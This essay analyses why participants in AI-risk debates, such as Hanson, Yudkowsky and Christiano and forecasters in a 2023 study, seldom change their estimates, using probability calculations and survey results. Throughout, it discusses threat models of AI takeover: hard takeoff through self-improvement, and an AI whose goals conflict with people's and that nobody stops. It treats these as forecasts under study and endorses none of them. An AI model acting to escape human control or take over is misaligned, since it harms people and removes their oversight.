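Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly died. As Astral Codex Ten put it, "these worlds look the same until you are dead". When two models make nearly the same predictions, evidence for one over the other accumulates very slowly. Suppose each year brings one observation that is 5% more likely under one view than the other. It then takes about 14 years to gather one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds, and about 49 years to raise someone's confidence in that view from 1% to 10%.

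The data on the GPT series of language models could fit both views. Matthew Barnett, a reader of the 2021 debate, pointed out that the series mostly continued an existing trend on one standard test of how well a model predicts text. Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have told from the trend which score would make a model useful. Yudkowsky agreed with Branwen and said that underlying trends might stay smooth even as the world ended. Christiano answered that he was happy to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any other measure Yudkowsky preferred.

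*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found a similar pattern among a wider group, guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The study used language models to break down their arguments into premises. Guests with opposite views on existential risk disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed on the present state of the technology, but not on how fast it would advance or whether people could recover from its failures. The study covers the reasons people gave in public, which may differ from the reasons that persuaded them.

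In laboratory science, opponents can sometimes run an experiment to get the evidence they need. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists designing a decisive test together. Nobody can run an AI takeoff in advance to test predictions about it. But even scholars who can run a test often report no clear change in anyone's beliefs, so the AI debates may be less unusual than they look.

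If the main problem was a shortage of evidence, estimates should move once the two models begin to predict different things. Something like this happened in 2026, when AI research sped up while the world economy stayed near its trend, and Christiano warned that AIs could take over within a year. Hanson's case is harder to interpret, because he had expected brain emulations to come first and machine learning overtook them by a wide margin. But his low estimate depended mainly on locality, and the leading AI companies have so far stayed close together, so he could reasonably say that his failed forecast was about a different question.

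### Spare arguments

Someone can lose an argument about one premise and keep nearly the same conclusion if other premises also lead to it. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that any one of his three reasons for expecting a hard takeoff might be enough. He knew this was awkward in a debate, because a speaker who offers several possibilities sounds unsure. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who had noticed that lawyers avoid telling a jury that the defendant had one of three motives, even though that claim is more probable than a claim about any single motive.

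Suppose each of three routes to a hard takeoff has a 40% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%. If an opponent proves one route impossible, the chance falls to 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Suppose there is also a 25% chance that the AI's goals conflict with ours and nobody stops it. Disproving one route then lowers the probability of a harmful takeover from 19.6% to 16%, a drop of only 3.6 percentage points.

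Sceptics can also concede a point without changing their estimates much. Someone who thinks a takeover requires six things to go wrong, and who puts the chance of all six at 1%, can accept that one of them is certain and raise their estimate only to about 2%.

In 2008, Yudkowsky stressed to Hanson that AI could become very capable by redesigning itself. By 2021, he accepted that AI had become very capable without doing so, but he kept his conclusion because he had other arguments for it.

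However, the calculation treats the three routes as unrelated. Suppose they all depend on the assumption that small changes to a mind can bring large gains, and that this assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each route has a 70% chance of working, and if it is false, each has a 10% chance. Each route still has a 40% chance overall, but the failure of one matters much more, because it is also evidence against the shared assumption.

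| Chance that at least one route works | All three possible | One ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Routes are independent | 78.4% | 64% |
| Routes share one assumption | 62.2% | 37% |

Yudkowsky told Ngo that self-improvement and consequentialism belonged to one picture of how minds work. The more his arguments depend on that picture, the more he should lower his estimate when one of them fails. He could answer that progress in the same years was also faster than he had argued for, which counted in his favour. We would need to know how strongly he thought his arguments were connected to judge whether he changed his estimate enough, and he never gave numbers for that.

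### Disagreement about method

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who was qualified to judge. Hanson wanted to leave the question to specialists in economic growth, but Yudkowsky replied that their experience was entirely with humans. He offered to consult the economist James Miller, who had written a guest post. Hanson preferred his colleague Garett Jones, who worked on intelligence and growth, and Yudkowsky agreed to accept an emailed reply. He said he would not necessarily trust the specialists, but would at least learn what standards Hanson was judging him by.

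One of Yudkowsky's arguments about speed shows how far his standards were from Hanson's. He reasoned that a fast computer chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century. This is a narrow range on a scale that runs from the shortest meaningful time in physics to the age of the universe, so an AI's self-improvement would probably take either less than a week or more than a century. Yudkowsky admitted that this version of the argument was naive. Hanson said it made him feel like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is.

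Hanson was right to be unimpressed by the argument, because it assumes that an AI is equally likely to land anywhere on a logarithmic scale, and nothing about AI supports that assumption. But Yudkowsky gave the argument some weight and Hanson gave it none, and small differences in trust add up quickly. By the end of the 2023 study, the two camps' median estimates were 20% and 0.12%, a difference in odds of a factor of about 208. Eight independent arguments would be enough to produce that difference if one camp gave each of them half the weight the other did, since 2⁸ is 256.

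The study's organisers saw signs that the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help anyone to forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics also tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

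Participants in the 2021 conversations reached a similar diagnosis. In a discussion that MIRI opened when the series ended, a reader asked why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one complete picture of the future, his "mainline", when other people did not. Christiano said he considered many possible futures and assigned probabilities across them. Shah could not see why anyone would want to discuss a single future when the future is so uncertain. Another participant replied that people who list separate hopeful features of a future can miss contradictions between them, like someone who claims to picture a number that is both odd and even. This participant asked Shah to describe one hopeful future to Yudkowsky in full detail.

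Christiano explained why describing specific futures might not help. Yudkowsky believed that some strong regularities should hold in nearly every future. When someone described a hopeful future, he looked for where it broke one of them and called that part improbable. The other person saw that part as just one unlikely detail among many, because "everyone agrees that every particular world is unlikely". Ngo thought that different attitudes to high-level abstractions had held back both his discussions with Yudkowsky and the foom debate. He suggested that people stop debating Yudkowsky's view and try to understand it from the inside, well enough to reach his conclusions themselves.

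Research on other subjects shows that people can keep disagreeing when they trust the same evidence to different degrees. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing and said it now held its original view more strongly. This may be bias, but it is reasonable for someone with good reason to distrust a method to discount its results.

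Differences of method probably best explain the gap in the 2023 study, where people understood each other's arguments but still gave them very different weight. It is harder to say whether these differences caused the disagreement or only justified it afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute raises the possibility that motives unrelated to truth played a part. In 2008, Yudkowsky suspected that he and Hanson were picturing very different outcomes, and that this was a "likely source of emotional fuel for the disagreement". The next day Hanson contrasted his own "dry account" of history with what he saw as Yudkowsky's saga of geniuses creating a God. Yudkowsky said that the description did not represent his views "even poorly". Both men were by then psychoanalysing each other, which Yudkowsky would soon warn against.

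### Shifting terms and missing numbers

People in these debates often confused each other by using one word for two things, as with "friendliness" in 2008 and "slow takeoff" in 2021. A more serious confusion was over how much an AI would have to improve. Hanson described Yudkowsky's AI as growing by over twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might take years to reach a critical point and then need to improve by two to six orders of magnitude to develop nanotechnology, with more growth after that.

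Hanson then explained that he was measuring total capacity to do things, roughly economic output. On that scale the whole world is about ten orders of magnitude bigger than one person, and he assumed an AI would have to outgrow the world to take it over. Yudkowsky was measuring how much the AI itself had to improve before it could make a decisive invention. His upper figure was six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold, the same amount Hanson had called nowhere near enough.

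Unclear terms wasted time, but they explain little of the gap between the two sides. Once this confusion was cleared up, Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how capable an AI must be to take over. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers in the podcast interviews left about 40% of their definitions unstated. But definitions played an especially large part only in the debate over AI companionship, where people disagreed about what counts as a genuine human connection.

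Changes in wording also make it hard to tell whether anyone's estimate moved. Hanson may have become less worried about AIs as a group between 2008 and 2024, or he may always have thought that danger was small. In most of the informal exchanges, nobody asked participants for probabilities before and after, so we would not know if someone had moved from 5% to 10%.

Missing records cannot be the main explanation, though, because people's estimates also moved little when organisers did ask for numbers. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presented the 2023 study as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Percentage points hide some of the movement, since one bit of evidence would lower a worried person's estimate from 20% to 11% but raise a sceptic's only from 0.12% to 0.24%. Measured in bits, the gap between the camps' medians shrank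 from about 8.4 to 7.7 during the study, or by 8%, and part of that came from the news rather than the discussions.

### How much movement would have been right

People who learn little that is new have little reason to change their estimates. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes et al., 2025) tested 6,181 people in the United States to see whether political ideology goes with rigid beliefs. It treated beliefs as rigid when people updated them less in line with the evidence. By that standard, nobody can call Hanson or Yudkowsky rigid without knowing how much evidence they gave each other. They had shared a blog and read each other's work before the debate, so each had probably already considered most of the other's arguments.

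Aumann's theorem limits this defence. Even if B has already heard all of A's arguments, B can still learn from the fact that A finds them convincing. B can ignore that only by assuming that A judges evidence badly, or that B has already taken A's opinion into account. The second assumption is reasonable for people who have known each other for years, but less so for forecasters who first met their opponents in 2023.

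If novelty matters, newcomers' estimates should move more than those of people who already know the arguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested this at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Both before and after the event, 89 of the roughly 180 people in the audience estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded.

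| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so having more room to move does not explain why the newcomers moved further. This supports the idea that people who know the arguments well have less to learn from hearing them again. The evidence about the experts is weak, because only two of the ten changed their answers. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, who co-wrote the study.

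### What onlookers took from the debates

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reported an earlier experiment in which essays about AI risk raised readers' concern by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. About two-thirds of the readers did not know who had written their essay, so the author's reputation probably contributed little to the change.

Onlookers can also learn from debates whether a view still has defenders. Fourteen months after Christiano published his essay on takeoff speeds, Gloor (2019) asked in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* where the replies were. He wrote that the longer nobody answered, the less likely he thought it was that supporters of fast takeoff were right. In the thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, someone familiar with the views of Yudkowsky and Soares replied that their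 silence did not mean they agreed, since they had other work to do and their views had many parts to explain.

When Yudkowsky did reply in 2021, some readers moved towards him. One of them, Rafael Harth, asked others to place themselves on a scale from 1 for Christiano to 9 for Yudkowsky, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the median went from 5 to 7. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff would come true fell by about 4% after the debate but was still 69%. At Jane Street ten years earlier, the main change had been that fewer people gave an opinion.

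Harth's survey had only 35 responses, all from people who had chosen to read a long transcript in which Yudkowsky did most of the arguing. People tend to move towards whatever case they have just read, even though they could have expected it to sound persuasive and allowed for that. One reader said the arguments had made Yudkowsky's model seem more plausible, but that someone who had expected a stronger case should have become less convinced of his conclusion.
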